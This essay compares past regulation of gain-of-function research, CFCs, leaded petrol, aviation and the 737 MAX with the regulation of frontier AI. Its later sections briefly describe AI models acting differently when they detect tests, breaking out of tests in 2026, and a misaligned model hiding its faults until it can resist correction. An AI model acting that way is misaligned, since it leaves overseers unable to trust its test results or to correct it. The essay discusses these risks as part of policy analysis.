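Gain-of-function research gives viruses and microbes new abilities, sometimes making them spread more easily. In 2012 two research groups made headlines by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The outcry led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Officials acted more broadly in 2014, after a series of accidents at US government laboratories. On 17 October they stopped new federal funding for the most worrying experiments while they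 reconsidered the risks and benefits, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

Under the definition from HHS, the US health department, the pause covered only projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Officials only encouraged other scientists to stop voluntarily. Ten of the 21 projects that the pause halted received exceptions and continued, according to The Blaze (2017).

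Critics say officials weakened it further by deciding that risky experiments fell outside the definition. A small group of scientists within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this work, advised on which proposals counted. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that NIH let experiments with hybrid coronaviruses go ahead in Wuhan because they did not meet the definition. Some of the hybrids later proved more infectious and harmful in mice engineered to carry human genes. NIH officials have defended the decision to let the experiments proceed. The definition would have caused problems even if everyone had acted in good faith, because it depended on predicting what a new virus would do before anyone had made it.

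A pause on "dangerous" AI training would run into the same difficulty. Developers can't fully predict what a training run will produce, and a company could describe a forbidden run as a routine update. A limit on computing power avoids much of this because an auditor can measure how much a run uses.

The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a framework for reviewing individual projects. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the framework, though some thought it left important questions unanswered. Eight years later the Trump administration suspended another 40 projects, and in 2026 it issued a stricter policy. The new policy, described in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), ends government funding for seven kinds of experiment and appears to cover every pathogen. It also has an independent committee,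 rather than the funding agencies, review doubtful projects.

Moving the decision away from the funding agencies seems a real improvement, but it came almost 12 years after the first funding pause. The scope may now be too wide, since about half of the 40 suspended projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lenient or too strict. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that other supporters of regulation also worry about its vague wording.

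Nobody knows whether any of this has made a pandemic less likely. An accident that starts one would be so rare that we can learn almost nothing about the quality of the rules from three years without one, or even twelve.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

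That wouldn't have been enough, but the negotiators had planned for corrections. Governments must review the limits at least every four years, using expert assessments. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. It took 13 years to get from the scientific warning to a treaty, but only five more to strengthen it twice.

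The CFC industry resisted regulation at first. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, as the threat of regulation returned, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The company stood to profit from selling the replacements, so its commercial interest was now closer to the public interest.

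Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Some producers have cheated, but instruments can detect the banned gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Distant instruments could not detect a secret AI training run in the same way.

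### Lead in petrol

Car companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 because the lead made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning the additive. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research into its safety, which makes this a clear case of captured science.

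The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to start reducing the lead in petrol in 1973, half a century after leaded petrol went on sale. Makers of lead additives sued and lost in 1976. New cars already needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust, so ordinary petrol stations sold it.

Once the reductions began, officials soon had evidence of their effect. A national health survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. The Reagan administration had been thinking of relaxing the limits, but this evidence helped persuade it to tighten them. The average blood lead level in young children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 in the 2010s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars,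 stopped in 2021.

The rules on leaded gasoline worked very well, but governments imposed them only after a generation of children had grown up breathing the fumes.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Around 1970, airline passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed on a flight. By 2018–2022 the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, making flying some 39 times safer. Better engines and navigation explain part of the improvement, and airlines had their own reasons to prevent crashes, which scare passengers away. But the system for learning from accidents also explains much of it. Independent investigators recover the flight recorders, work out what went wrong and publish their findings, and regulators can then order every airline to make the same repair.

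During many of those years, the Civil Aeronautics Board was protecting established airlines from new competitors, which George Stigler used as an example of regulatory capture. An industry can evidently capture the rules on fares and routes while safety keeps improving.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some of a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2019, its acting head estimated that the agency would need another 10,000 staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But the manufacturer still pays the employees who do these checks. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who responded reported a problem with undue pressure.

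Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people. In December FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason, killing 157.

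China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the US followed two days later. The plane did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020, and Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of delegated work.

The FAA has tens of thousands of employees and decades of experience with aircraft. If it could miss a serious fault because it relied on the manufacturer's staff, a small AI agency could easily make the same mistake. The independent verifiers that several American states are considering would at least not be the developer's employees, though in most schemes the developer would still pay them.

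### Which precedents count?

In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, tlevin objected that regulatory failures like NEPA prove little unless they are more common than successes or more relevant to AI. tlevin's examples of successful regulation included the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs, the Clean Air Act, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting.

NEPA is evidence that a specific, successful campaign can backfire, but not of how often that happens. Tabarrok calls the environmental movement of the 1970s a reasonable upper bound on what AI safety lobbying could achieve, but judges the movement mainly by NEPA. The same movement pushed for the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave officials the power to take lead out of petrol. AI safety advocates should be very happy to achieve as much.

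However, tlevin hasn't shown that successes are more common either. That would require a complete list of regulations and a way to judge each one. People tend to write about laws that worked brilliantly or failed badly, and forget the mediocre ones. Both debaters also picked examples that suited them, so we can't use these six cases to estimate what share of regulations succeed. We can't even be sure whether each of the six succeeded, because we can't observe what would have happened with lighter rules for nuclear power or no ozone treaty.

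The history of regulating dangerous technologies cannot include a failure that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. A long record of survivable failures is therefore weak evidence that the next failure will be survivable.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

Relevance is easier to examine than frequency. The table compares the cases on four features that seem to make regulation easier.

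| | Can officials measure the hazard? | Are there few producers? | Was there a substitute? | Could people learn from accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects under NEPA | Partly; effects vary by site | No | Often another site or design | Usually |
| Nuclear power | Yes, radiation | Yes | Yes, but often a dirtier one | Yes, at a high price |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly; inspectors can track bomb material | Yes | Not in the eyes of governments that want them | Hardly |
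| Gain-of-function research | Not before the experiment | No | Sometimes | Not from a pandemic |
| CFCs | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes, within a few years | The damage was slow and mostly reversible |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, in blood | Yes | Yes | Yes, though many children suffered lasting harm |
| Aviation | Yes, crashes | Yes, for large aircraft | Engineers could repair the design | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Capability partly, alignment poorly | Yes, at the frontier | Not yet for very capable systems | From small failures, but perhaps not from a large one |

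AI looks most like the successes in having few producers, since only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, much as a handful made CFCs. This advantage may not last, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a model once its weights are public. Koonin also argues that regulating how people use AI within a country is broadly feasible, but regulating development at the global frontier is much harder. Lead and aircraft safety were mainly problems of the easier kind, since a country could take lead out of its own petrol without waiting for its rivals.

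Alignment is harder to measure than lead exposure. A blood test for lead gave the same result whether an oil company or a paediatrician paid for it, which made lead's defenders easier to refute. No test of alignment is nearly as good, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects signs that it is being tested.

Substitutes made the ozone and lead rules much cheaper to obey. No one knows how to safely build AI far more capable than people, so a strict rule would have to forbid it and leave companies with nothing equivalent to sell. They would presumably resist such a rule harder than DuPont did. But DuPont's history suggests that companies look harder for a safe alternative when they expect a ban on the dangerous product. Finding a new refrigerant was a familiar sort of chemistry problem, though, and alignment may take much longer.

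### When the first failure could be final

Being able to learn from accidents matters most because it makes up for many other weaknesses. Officials who are slow, ignorant or too close to the industry can still improve if each disaster exposes their mistakes and they can try again.

Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of a major accident each year, and regulators halve that risk after each accident. After three accidents, the annual risk is down to about 0.6%. But if the first accident is irreversible, equally capable regulators never get to use what they learn from it, and the chance of disaster within 20 years is 64%. To lower that chance, they would have to reduce the 5% annual risk before the first accident.

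Nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research are the cases here that most resemble AI, and they are the least reassuring. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to good management and how much to luck.

Regulators can, up to a point, learn from small failures instead of large ones. Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and in most cases an honest report of an unintentional violation protects them from a penalty. They have sent in more than two million reports, so investigators can learn about many dangers before anyone dies. AI developers had many comparable incidents in 2026, when models broke out of tests without causing a catastrophe. A similar reporting system for AI would cost little and wouldn't require officials to know how to align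 AI.

But near misses help prevent a disaster only if they resemble it. Unlike a faulty sensor, a capable, misaligned model might hide its fault by behaving well until it had enough power to resist correction. The small incidents would then come mostly from less capable models, and fixing those models' faults might not prevent the disaster.

Governments can also act on a prediction, though early on nobody knows enough to choose the right rule, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol partly overcame it. They signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, but they had a well-understood chemical theory, measurements of the ozone loss and several decades in which to correct a mistake. On AI, officials have a growing number of incidents, but experts disagree about what they mean, and there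 may be much less time to correct a mistake.
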